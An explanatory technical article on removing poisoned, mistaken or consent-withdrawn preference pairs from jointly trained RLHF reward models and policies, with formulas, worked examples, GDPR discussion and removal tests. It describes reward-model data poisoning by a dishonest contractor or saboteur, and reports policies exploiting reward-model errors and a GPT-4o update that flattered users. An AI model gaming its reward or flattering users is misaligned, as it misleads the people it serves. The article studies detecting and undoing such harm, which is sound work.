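# Removing preference data from jointly trained reward models and policies

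## How preference data shapes a reward model and a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model, most often a language model, on people's judgements of its output. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They fit a reward model to those choices so that it gives any response a numerical score, then train the policy, the model that writes the responses, to score well. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers start from comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and because nobody can write down a formula for what people value.

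After training, the policy runs without the reward model. If a developer later discovers that some of the comparisons were bad, deleting them and refitting the reward model will not change the policy's outputs.

### From comparisons to scores

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, two responses and a label marking which response a person preferred. The preferred response is usually written y_w and the other y_l. Before collecting any pairs, developers normally fine-tune the policy on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). The fine-tuned model then generates the responses for the pairs. The reward model has its own parameters, φ, and assigns each response a score r_φ(x, y). It often begins as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number.

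The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links scores to choices. It sets the probability that a person prefers y_1 to y_2 at

P(y_1 preferred to y_2 | x) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a response with a lead of two points wins about 88% of the time. Fitting the reward model means choosing φ so that the recorded labels become as probable as possible, which is the same as minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss:

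L(φ) = − average over all pairs of log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)).

Each pair raises the score of y_w and lowers the score of y_l. The update is weighted by the probability that the reward model currently gives to the opposite label, so the labels it rates least likely get the most weight. If the model already scores one response two points above the other, a new pair that agrees has a weight of 0.12, while a pair with the label flipped has a weight of 0.88 in the opposite direction, about seven times as much. A few wrong labels among many consistent ones can therefore have a disproportionate effect, at least early on, before the consistent pairs counteract them.

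The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows that two reward functions predict the same choices and lead to the same optimal policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. For example, adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy. Comparing a reward model before and after a deletion therefore requires looking at score differences, since the raw scores can change a lot without any effect.

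### From scores to behaviour

The policy has parameters θ and gives each response a probability π_θ(y|x). The standard training objective asks for high scores and charges for straying from a fixed starting point:

maximize E[r_φ(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

The expectation is over prompts and the policy's own responses. The reference policy, π_ref, is usually the fine-tuned model from which this stage began. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse to a single high-scoring response.

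Because a response is a string of discrete tokens, developers cannot pass a gradient from the score straight back through the sampled text, so they use reinforcement learning instead. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes the better-scoring responses more likely. This stage uses only prompts and the reward model, not the human labels, so no entry in the policy's training log refers to a particular comparison.

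The objective has an exact solution, which is useful for reasoning about deletions:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by an exponential in its score. Because the score is divided by β, a smaller β amplifies errors in the reward model. Suppose some bad comparisons give one response an undeserved lead of half a point over another. That lead multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by about 2.7 when β is 0.5, and by about 148 when β is 0.1.

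The formula describes an ideal case. Computing Z(x) for real text is impractical, and a training run uses a limited sample of responses and a network that can only approximate the optimum. Two runs against the same reward model will therefore produce slightly different policies.

### One pass, repeated rounds, or a single network

In the simplest arrangement, developers train a reward model on comparisons and then use it to train a policy, with each stage happening once. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, uses an existing open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, to score its policy's responses. It takes prompts from the preference dataset HH-RLHF but doesn't use the dataset's human labels in the reinforcement learning. The comparisons that shaped this policy's rewards are the ones used to train the Skywork model, so a deletion request would have to start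 with that model's makers and then somehow reach everyone who had used it.

Iterated training repeats this cycle, as *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes. The current policy writes responses, people (or another model standing in for them) rank these, and the developers refit the reward model on the rankings and train the policy again. The reward model's data therefore depend on the policy, which depends on the previous reward model. Ding and colleagues criticize most methods for ignoring this dependence, and they treat training the two models as a bilevel problem, in which one optimization sits inside another.

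*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop at Meta, covering 15 successive versions of a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After releasing each version, Meta gathered conversations with it, had annotators compare alternative responses, trained Bradley-Terry reward models on those comparisons and produced the next policy. Meta used the reward model both to score responses for reinforcement learning and to pick the best of several candidate responses to each prompt as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The reference policy also changed, because it was a running average of earlier checkpoints. An early comparison in a system like this can therefore affect later versions in several ways.

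On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored Version 12's responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, against a usual range of 50 to 65%. On internal prompts the figure was 43.7%, and the depth of real users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the reward model, with the policy producing responses that the reward model scored unreliably. The episode illustrates how much a policy can exploit errors in its reward model, even when nobody has poisoned the data.

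Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the exact solution above so that the reward appears in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss in θ alone:

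L(θ) = − average over all pairs of log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]).

In DPO, one network is both the policy and, implicitly, a reward model, and it learns directly from the labelled pairs. DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution, but this match may not hold exactly in practice. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that, under fairly mild assumptions, DPO and a broad family of related losses cannot improve a policy where the reference is weak without also making it somewhat worse where the reference was already ideal. Findings about deleting pairs from a DPO model may therefore not transfer fully to a separate reward model and policy.

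A reward model and a policy count as jointly trained when they are separate models and the policy has learned from the reward model's scores. This includes a single pass, in which the reward model influences the policy, and iterated training, in which each influences the other. Plain DPO doesn't qualify because it has no second model that could be left uncorrected when data is removed, but it is a useful comparison. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a difficulty that this separation creates. Preference data compare two responses, but the policy produces one response at a time, so standard techniques for making a language model forget a training example can't be applied directly.

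### Where learned reward models stand now

Developers rely less on reward models than they did a few years ago. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, they often reward correctness directly. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose reinforcement learning used only such checks, partly to avoid the noise of a trained reward model. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a shift towards rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model grades one by one.

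Human comparisons are still used alongside these. NVIDIA trained its open model *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) with checkable rewards across 21 environments, and used a learned reward model throughout that stage and again in a separate RLHF stage near the end. The reward model is generative, meaning that it is a large language model that writes out its reasoning about the responses before judging them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on a smaller sibling, cites evidence that generative reward models generalize better than Bradley-Terry ones and are harder for a policy to exploit. Generative reward models still learn from human rankings, but through reinforcement learning that rewards judgments matching those rankings, so the loss given above describes them only loosely, though it does describe the preference models in Meta's loop.

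The same comparisons can also end up in several systems. Nemotron 3 Nano and Super both drew on the public dataset HelpSteer3 and on votes from visitors to Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) then reused Nano's preference data for a different policy.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes furthest in merging the reward model and the policy. DeepSeek dropped conventional scalar reward models and had the policy network judge responses against rubrics. It trained the network to judge and to generate responses together, using only a small set of human annotations. Because both abilities share the same weights, any correction to how the network judges responses also changes how it writes them, in ways that the mathematics of two separate models does not predict.

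### Why developers take comparisons out

The removed set, S, is the set of preference pairs whose influence a developer wants to remove. One reason to remove them is sabotage. For example, a contractor might label honestly except when a prompt mentions a certain company's product, and then always mark the more flattering response as better. Unlike the contractor, the developer doesn't know exactly which pairs are poisoned, so they have to infer S from odd behaviour or statistical traces in the data, and will probably miss some poisoned pairs and include some honestly labelled ones.

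Ordinary error is more common, and usually easier to trace to a source. Vendors deliver comparisons in weekly batches, and Lambert writes that buyers can expect to throw out a larger share of the early ones for poor quality. He also lists biases found in honest labellers, including a preference for long answers and flattery. If one week's labellers misread their instructions and rewarded length, the developer knows which batch is suspect but perhaps not which labels are wrong. Deleting the whole batch would also discard sound judgements.

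OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. According to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the update added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened its main reward signal. The clicks rated single responses rather than comparing responses, and OpenAI did not blame them alone. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of the model. Doing so three days after release lost little, but it would have lost much more if the bad feedback had come in ten versions earlier.

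A later case is a useful analogy, though the fault lay in a reward signal rather than in anyone's labels. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces ChatGPT's overuse of goblin metaphors to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which unintentionally gave high rewards for metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", and that a feedback loop in training spread the metaphors to other modes. OpenAI removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data.

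The third reason is that a user may withdraw consent. Many applications now show users two answers and ask which is better, and some companies train on the replies. If a user later withdraws permission for that use, the company can list the affected pairs exactly, provided its records tie each choice to an account. The labels may be good, and the model may get slightly worse without them. When labels are poisoned or mistaken, the developer mainly wants a better-behaved policy and might accept any repair that produces one. A user who withdraws consent is asking for erasure, which requires a policy like the one that would exist if the company had never used those choices. Good behaviour alone cannot show that the policy meets this requirement.

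In all these cases, the developer can delete the pairs and refit the reward model on the remaining data. This corrects the reward model, but the effect on the policy still has to be determined.

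## What counts as removing the data, and how to test it

To check whether a removal worked, a developer needs to know what result it should have produced. Researchers in machine unlearning, the study of how to take data out of trained models, usually aim for the model that would exist if nobody had ever used the data. Here the target is the counterfactual pair, meaning the reward model and the policy that the same training procedure would have produced without the removed set S.

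Let D be the stored preference pairs and T the whole training procedure, which produces a reward model φ and a policy θ. T has several sources of randomness, such as the order of the data and the responses sampled from the policy. T(D) is therefore a probability distribution over pairs (φ, θ), and so is the counterfactual.

### Two versions of the counterfactual

If the developer collected every comparison before training the policy, the counterfactual is T(D∖S), the same procedure run on everything except the removed pairs S. In iterated training the counterfactual is less clear, because the removed pairs also affected which comparisons came later.

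Suppose user A's labels in the first round favour flattering answers, so the first policy learns to flatter. In the second round, the developer shows user B two responses from that policy. Both are flattering, and B picks the one with fewer factual errors. If A then asks the developer to remove A's data, should B's comparison stay?

The fixed-log counterfactual is the reward model and policy that result from retraining on the stored comparisons, exactly as the developer recorded them, with annotator A's removed. It keeps any influence A's labels had on later comparisons through the policies that generated them. In the rerun counterfactual, the developer would go back to the point before A's first label and collect every later comparison again, using policies that A never shaped.

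B chose honestly, and A affected the choice only by shaping the responses B saw. If the reward model could represent B's preferences exactly and had plenty of comparisons for every kind of response, it would learn the same score differences from the old log as from a new one. But real logs have gaps. Both responses B compared were flattering, so B's label doesn't show whether B likes flattery. Without A, B might have compared a flattering answer with a plain one and chosen the plain one. The rerun reward model would then score flattery lower, while the fixed-log model might score flattering and plain answers about equally. So A influenced which of B's preferences the developer recorded, even though B's label is accurate.

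*Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2026) defines a user's data in a way that fits the rerun version, as a tree containing the user's responses to every sequence of actions the learner might have taken. B's data then include the choices B would have made between responses B never saw, while a log stores only one branch of the tree. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) also uses the rerun version, for robots that learn from people's corrections, and points out that a real operator cannot compute it because nobody can ask the other users to repeat weeks of corrections.

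A developer could avoid the question by discarding B's label too, along with everything else collected after A's first label. In a loop as long as Meta's, with 15 versions, removing one early comparison this way would discard nearly the whole dataset. A developer can usually build only the fixed-log counterfactual, so a corrected reward model and policy can pass every practical test and still differ from the rerun pair.

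### Exact removal, approximate removal and suppression

Two training runs on identical data end with different weights, so exact removal can't mean reproducing one particular pair of models. Nguyen-Tang and Arora instead require equality in distribution. Applied to a reward model and a policy, and to the fixed log, the condition is

Pr[U(T(D), S) ∈ E] = Pr[T(D∖S) ∈ E] for every set of outcomes E,

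where U is the removal procedure and each outcome is a reward model together with its policy. Retraining both models from scratch without S meets this condition by construction, and some cheaper algorithms also meet it.

Nobody can confirm exact removal by inspecting the finished weights. Liu (2024) explains in *Machine Unlearning in 2024* that different datasets can produce the same model. For example, if several points lie exactly on a line, deleting one leaves the fitted line unchanged. An outsider who asked for removal would therefore need records of what the developer did. Liu considers it an advantage of exact methods that "the algorithm is the proof" of removal.

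Approximate removal allows a small difference between the two distributions. One measure of it is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to any set of outcomes:

TV(P, Q) = max over E of |P(E) − Q(E)|.

Exact removal makes this distance zero. At a distance of 0.05, the best possible test on a single resulting pair could flag corrected models only five percentage points more often than it wrongly flagged retrained ones. Nobody has settled how small the distance should be, and Nguyen-Tang and Arora give this as a reason to prefer exact removal. Many methods called approximate have no proven bound on the distance. Liu calls these methods empirical unlearning. The developer fine-tunes the model until it seems to behave like a retrained one, and can check this only by testing.

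Suppression aims only to stop a particular behaviour. A developer can do this with an output filter, an instruction in the prompt or further training against the behaviour. The removed data may still affect the rest of the policy.

The formula for the optimal policy shows how much of the data's effect can remain. Suppose a policy writes three kinds of product review, and under the reference policy half are balanced, a quarter flattering and a quarter critical. Without a dishonest contractor's labels, the reward model would score all three equally, so the counterfactual policy would match the reference. With β set to 1, suppose the labels raise the score of flattering reviews by two points and lower that of critical ones by two. The developer then trains the policy to flatter less, which leaves the odds between balanced and critical reviews at the level the labels produced.

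| Policy | Balanced | Flattering | Critical | TV distance from counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Trained on the contractor's labels | 21% | 78% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Flattery trained down to zero | 94% | 0% | 6% | 0.44 |
| Flattery trained down to 25% | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.20 |

Eliminating flattery entirely reduces the distance by less than a fifth. Even when the policy flatters at exactly the right rate, it writes only a fifth as many critical reviews as it should. This is because the contractor's labels also discouraged criticism, and the developer corrected only the flattery.

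The same example shows why the developer has to check both models. If they refit the reward model without the contractor's labels, it can match its counterfactual while the policy stays at 0.53. If they instead restore a policy from before the contractor was hired but keep the current reward model, the policy matches its counterfactual only until the next round of training, when training on the reward model's scores brings the flattery back.

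### What EU law requires when someone withdraws consent

A person who withdraws consent may want the counterfactual pair, but the legal test is different. Under Article 7(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can withdraw consent at any time, but this doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. Article 17 then lets them have their data erased "without undue delay" if there is no other lawful basis for processing it, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. Training that relied on valid consent therefore stays lawful, but unless the company has another lawful basis, it must delete the stored comparisons and can't train on them again. Whether it must also change models it has already trained depends on whether they still contain personal data.

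The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. Regulators therefore have to judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain such data through queries, using means reasonably likely to be used. The GDPR does not apply to running an anonymous model.

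The European Data Protection Board says that regulators can order a company that trained a model on unlawfully processed data to erase part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. Regulators must weigh whether the order is proportionate, and may consider remedies such as retraining. The Board is discussing data that were processed unlawfully from the start, so what it says here applies only by analogy when someone withdraws valid consent after training.

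The Opinion also covers models that pass from one company to another. Article 19 requires notifying those who received the data when it is erased, and the EDPB suggests that this may oblige a model's developer to notify a company that deploys the model. The Opinion's scenarios do not include a model trained on another model's scores. Under the Opinion's reasoning, a regulator would have to ask whether the policy contains personal data, even if the reward model clearly does.

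Two drafts that the EDPB adopted on 7 July 2026 leave this position largely unchanged. According to *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect, and may be anonymous for one organization but not for another. A company that can match choices to accounts might therefore have duties that a later user of its reward model does not. The draft expressly gives no guidance on provisions that require erasing the original data. The other draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), was open for comment until 30 October. The EDPB concedes there that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training, though it is discussing scraped data, for which companies rarely rely on consent.

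A preference label may change how a policy writes without leaving anything in the policy that someone could trace to the person who gave the label. A company could therefore pass the European Data Protection Board's anonymity test with a policy that is very different from one trained without that person's data.

### Measuring distance from a retrained pair

The most direct test is to retrain both models without S and measure how far the corrected pair is from the retrained pair. For policies, the developer can compare the probabilities that the corrected and retrained versions give to the same responses. For reward models, they should compare how much each version's scores differ between responses to the same prompt.

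Some distance will remain even after a perfect removal, because two training runs that differ only in random seed produce different models. The distance between such runs is the noise floor, and a corrected pair can't be expected to get closer than that. To measure the floor, the developer retrains several times without S and averages the distances between runs. Each run should use new seeds for both the reward model and the policy, since reusing one reward model would leave out part of the randomness and set the floor too low.

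Pathak and Krishna turn this into a share of influence left:

r = d(corrected, counterfactual) / d(deployed, counterfactual).

Here d is the distance, "deployed" means the policy before any correction, and r is the corrected policy's distance from the counterfactual divided by the deployed policy's distance from it. The lowest r that noise allows is the noise floor divided by the same denominator, and this minimum is subtracted from r. If the deployed policy is 0.50 from the counterfactual, the corrected policy is 0.20 from it and the noise floor is 0.10, then r is 0.4 and the minimum is 0.2, so the correction has left 20% of the original distance beyond what noise explains.

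A developer who has the retrained pair could just deploy it, so the test is most useful for checking a removal method on small models before applying it to large ones. The test also has little power when S is small. If one user's 50 comparisons changed the policy by less than a new seed would, a method that does nothing would pass.

Average distance can also hide differences between distributions. A procedure that always returned the same typical retrained pair would be well within the noise floor but would not be exact. A 2023 NeurIPS competition, which Liu describes, tested the distributions more fully. Entrants produced 512 unlearned versions of a small image classifier, and the organizers measured how well an attacker could tell these from 512 retrained ones. On a scale where higher is better, retrained models scored about 0.19, the winning entry about 0.12 and a simple baseline about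 0.06. Retraining a large language model 512 times would be far too expensive.

### Probing behaviour

A test that takes less compute is to give the policy prompts that used to trigger the bad behaviour and count how often it still appears. The right comparison is the counterfactual policy's rate, which may not be zero. In the example above, the counterfactual policy still flatters in a quarter of its reviews. A developer who can't retrain has to estimate that rate, perhaps from a version of the policy that predates S.

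Probes also depend on the developer knowing what to look for. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, trained a reward model on Python examples and then trained a policy against it. With a very weak KL penalty, the policy answered every prompt with "#", the character that starts a Python comment. In one part of the data, every example had a positive label and comments made up 40 to 50% of the lines. The researchers suspect that the reward model learned to associate comments with high scores. Nobody had set out to reward comments, so a developer checking for leaked code or poor answers would have had no reason to test for this behavior.

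### Looking for traces of the removed pairs

Membership inference tests whether a model's training data included a particular example. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed a version for preference pairs called PREMIA. For each pair it calculates

Δρ = π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) − π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x).

A high value means that training raised the probability of the preferred response more than that of the rejected one, which suggests the pair was in the training data. The researchers report results as AUROC, the chance that the test ranks a random training pair above a random unseen one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

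On answers from Stack Exchange, the test reached 0.93 for a Mistral-7B model trained with DPO but only 0.52 for one trained with a reward model and PPO. The PPO policy had still learned from the comparisons. Its average reward was −0.77, compared with −1.95 for the fine-tuned model it started from and −1.04 for the DPO model. Feng and colleagues attribute the low test result to PPO never training the policy directly on the labelled pairs.

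For jointly trained models this is a serious limitation. The policy would have passed the test before anyone removed any data, so passing afterwards is no evidence of removal. Even with DPO, the result depends on the task. On film reviews, where the policy only had to write positively, the same test gave 0.56 for Mistral-7B. A developer should run the test on the uncorrected policy first, and disregard a later pass if that policy also passes.

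Tests for memorized text can also miss the data's influence on a policy. Pappu and colleagues counted an example as memorized if the policy nearly reproduced it and a control model that had not trained on it did not. The control is needed because any competent model can complete predictable text, such as a closing bracket. Policies memorized 17.6% of one set of examples when fine-tuned on them directly, but 0.9% when the examples were used only to train the reward model. The same reward model was used in the experiment where the policy produced only "#", so data can strongly affect a policy that reproduces almost none of it.

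Better attacks may find more leakage. *Leaky Students* (2026) studies distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's judgement of the student's own outputs. It found that newly generated text revealed training examples that tests on fixed answers could miss. PREMIA uses fixed answers, so it might also miss training examples when testing PPO policies, but this is only an analogy. Membership attacks can demonstrate a leak but can't put an upper limit on how much leaks, as *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) notes.

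The reward model is a more promising place to look because it trains directly on the labels. Pappu and colleagues found that reward models trained on their file-path examples clearly separated the positive examples from the negative ones, while a reward model not trained on them gave both groups similar scores. A developer can check whether a corrected reward model still separates the removed responses more sharply than comparable responses it never trained on. These tests need the removed pairs, so a company that has to erase them must finish any testing it is entitled to do before deleting them.

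### Training again as a test

Liu points out that empirical unlearning can be undone, which suggests testing how quickly the policy relearns the old behaviour. The developer trains both the corrected policy and a policy retrained without S on a few examples of that behaviour. If the retrained policy starts flattering again after 400 examples and the corrected one after only 40, the correction probably hid the behaviour without removing what produced it.

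The comparison with a retrained policy is essential because most models will eventually learn to flatter. Slow relearning is also ambiguous, since a correction that damaged the policy could make it slower to learn anything. Liu's point is about unlearning in general, so it is still unclear how well relearning speed detects leftover preference data.

Another test is to train a fresh policy on the corrected reward model, starting from a reference policy that predates S, and check whether the old behaviour returns. If it does, and a policy trained the same way on a reward model retrained without S does not show it, the corrected reward model is still influenced by S and would pass that influence on in the next round of training. A low β makes the test more sensitive because it magnifies small differences in score. It also makes it easier for the policy to exploit reward model errors unrelated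 to S, so both runs need the same β.

A clean result here applies only to the reward model, and only to the prompts and behaviour tested. The deployed policy may still flatter. The developer can test it by repeating the training from that policy, with the same reward model and number of steps. If the resulting policy still flatters but the one trained from the reference policy does not, the remaining influence is in the deployed policy's weights.

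## How one comparison's influence passes through the reward model into the policy

In one-pass training, a preference pair affects the policy only by changing the reward model's scores. A developer can therefore work out the effect of deleting a set S by finding how far the reward model's parameters φ move without S, and then how far the best policy moves when φ does. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng et al., 2024) treats alignment as one problem, in which the fit to human data depends on a search for the best policy. If the human data consist only of comparisons, the fit no longer depends on the policy, and the problem splits into the two stages of ordinary RLHF, fitting the reward model and then training the policy on it. In iterated training, the two stages are no longer separate because the policy also affects the comparisons.

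### A case small enough to solve exactly

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and β is 0.25. Honest labellers compare the two responses 40 times and choose A 30 times. A saboteur then adds 50 poisoned labels, all favouring B.

The reward model has only one quantity to learn here, the gap g = r(A) − r(B). The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when σ(g) equals the share of labels that favour A, so g is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A labels to B labels. The honest labels give g = ln(30/10) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. With the poisoned labels included, g = ln(30/60) = −ln 2 ≈ −0.69.

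The optimal policy's odds of picking A over B are e^(g/β). Since 1/β is 4, these odds equal the fourth power of the ratio of A labels to B labels. With the honest labels, the ratio is 3, so the odds are 81 to 1 and the policy picks A with probability 81/82. With the poisoned labels, the ratio is 1/2, so the odds are 1 to 16 and the probability falls to 1/17.

| Stage | Labels for A and B | Reward gap | Probability that the policy picks A |
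|---|---|---|---|
| Both models trained on all the labels | 30 and 60 | −0.69 | 1/17 (6%) |
| Poisoned labels deleted, reward model refitted | 30 and 10 | 1.10 | 1/17 (6%) |
| Counterfactual pair | 30 and 10 | 1.10 | 81/82 (99%) |

Deleting the poisoned labels and refitting the reward model returns the gap between the scores for A and B to exactly what it would have been without those labels. The reward model now scores B more than a point below A, but the policy still picks B 16 times out of 17 because nobody has retrained it.

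The counterfactual is easy to calculate with one prompt and two responses. For models with billions of parameters, developers have to either retrain or estimate the change from the models they already have.

### From the labels to the reward model

An influence function is a first-order estimate of how trained parameters change when the weight of a training example changes. To derive it for preference pairs, let ℓ_i(φ) be the Bradley-Terry loss on pair i, and add the losses up instead of averaging them. At the fitted φ, the gradients of all the pairs sum to zero. Now reduce the weight of every pair in S from 1 to 1 − ε. The parameters move to a new point φ(ε), where the gradients again balance:

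Σ_all ∇ℓ_i(φ(ε)) − ε · Σ_S ∇ℓ_i(φ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating this with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H · dφ/dε = ∇ℓ_S. Here ∇ℓ_S is the summed gradient of the removed pairs, and H is the Hessian of the full loss, the matrix of its second derivatives. Full deletion means ε = 1, so following the same slope all the way gives

Δφ ≈ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_S.

For a single pair, the loss gradient is −(1 − p)[∇r(x, y_w) − ∇r(x, y_l)], where p is the probability the reward model assigns to the recorded label. Deleting a label therefore changes little when p is high.

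The Hessian H measures how strongly the data constrain φ. Where many comparisons constrain the same scores, the loss curves steeply and deletions have little effect. Ten bad labels can therefore distort scores more on an obscure topic than on a common one. H may have no inverse, because some changes to φ, such as those that add a constant to every score for one prompt, leave the loss unchanged. Researchers usually add a small constant to H's diagonal, which is called damping. In large models, they also have to approximate the inverse.

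The resulting change in any score is

Δr(x, y) ≈ ∇r(x, y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_S.

Comparisons in S can change the reward model's scores for prompts that never appeared in S. For example, a dishonest contractor's labels on one company's products can change the scores for other companies' products if the reward model uses the same parameters for both.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied this method to reward models built on Llama-3-8B. They flipped 6.56% of the labels in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF to favour longer responses, and in another version flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. They then estimated how much each pair raised the reward model's loss on a validation set chosen to expose the bias. For length, this set contained 2,629 pairs in which the preferred response was helpful and short.

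The influence scores identified the flipped labels better than GPT-4o or standard outlier detectors. When the researchers applied the method to the original data, human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs to be mislabelled. These results support using influence functions to find suspect pairs. Estimating how much the reward model will change after a deletion is harder, because the scores must be accurate in size as well as in ranking. The experiments covered only the reward model, so they do not show how the flipped labels would have affected a policy.

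### From the reward model to the policy

In logarithms, the formula for the optimal policy is

log π(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

When φ changes, the reference policy stays the same, and the derivative of log Z(x) is 1/β times the average of ∇r over the policy's own responses. This gives

dπ(y|x)/dφ = (1/β) π(y|x) [∇r(x, y) − E_π∇r].

*Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general version of this expression for tasks with many steps. It replaces the bracket with the gradient of the advantage, where the advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action. When each response counts as a single step, the general version reduces to the expression above.

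Multiplying this derivative by Δφ gives the estimated effect of the deletion on the policy:

Δπ(y|x) ≈ (1/β) π(y|x) [Δr(x, y) − E_πΔr].

The bracketed term is the difference between the change in one response's score and the average change across the policy's responses, so a deletion that shifts every score for a prompt equally has no effect.

The same formula gives the change in how often a behaviour occurs. The rate of flattery, for instance, changes by approximately 1/β times the covariance between flattery and Δr among the policy's responses. A developer could estimate this by sampling responses from the current policy and scoring them with both the old and the corrected reward model.

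As in the exact formula, a small β magnifies the effect of any given reward change. Because the linear formula multiplies by π(y|x), it predicts little change for a response the policy almost never gives. The prediction can therefore be far too low when the removed labels had suppressed a good response. In the earlier product-review example, with β at 1, a contractor's labels cut critical reviews from 25% to about 1%. Even with the exact change in reward, the linear formula predicts that removing those labels would bring critical reviews back only to 6%, when they would actually return to 25%.

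The derivation also assumes that S was not used to train the reference policy. If it was, the removed pairs also affect the policy through π_ref, because any change in log π_ref adds to log π without being divided by β. Meta's chat models would have had this problem, because their reference policy was an average of earlier checkpoints.

### Where linear estimates fail

The estimates work well for one comparison. In the two-response example, the formulas predict that deleting a single poisoned label will raise the probability of A by 0.0037, and the exact increase is 0.0038. Scaling this estimate to all 50 poisoned labels predicts an increase of about 0.18, to 0.24, but the true probability after deleting them is 0.99.

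Both steps contribute to this error. When fitted to the poisoned data, the reward model gives A a one-third chance of winning. The 50 removed labels each have a gradient of 1/3, so ∇ℓ_S is 50/3. Each of the 90 labels adds (1/3)(2/3) = 2/9 to the curvature, so H is 20. The influence function therefore predicts that the gap will change by (50/3)/20 = 0.83, while the actual change is ln 3 + ln 2 = 1.79.

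The estimate is too small because H includes the curvature of the 50 labels being deleted. Each deletion gives the remaining poisoned labels more leverage. The first deletion moves the gap by 0.017 and the last by 0.095, but the influence function gives every deletion about the same effect as the first.

A Newton step uses the same gradient with the Hessian of the remaining data, which is 40 × 2/9 = 8.89. The predicted change becomes 1.88, slightly more than the actual change.

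| Method | Estimated reward gap | Estimated probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function, then the linearized policy formula | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Influence function, then the exact policy formula | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Newton step, then the exact policy formula | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| True reward change, then the linearized policy formula | 1.10 | 0.46 |
| Exact solution | 1.10 | 0.99 |

The Newton estimate of the change is 9/4 times the influence estimate, the ratio of 90 labels to 40. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) derives this correction for removing identical copies of one training point. The correction is larger when little of the remaining data bears on the same question as the removed points, as would be the case with an organized attack on one narrow topic.

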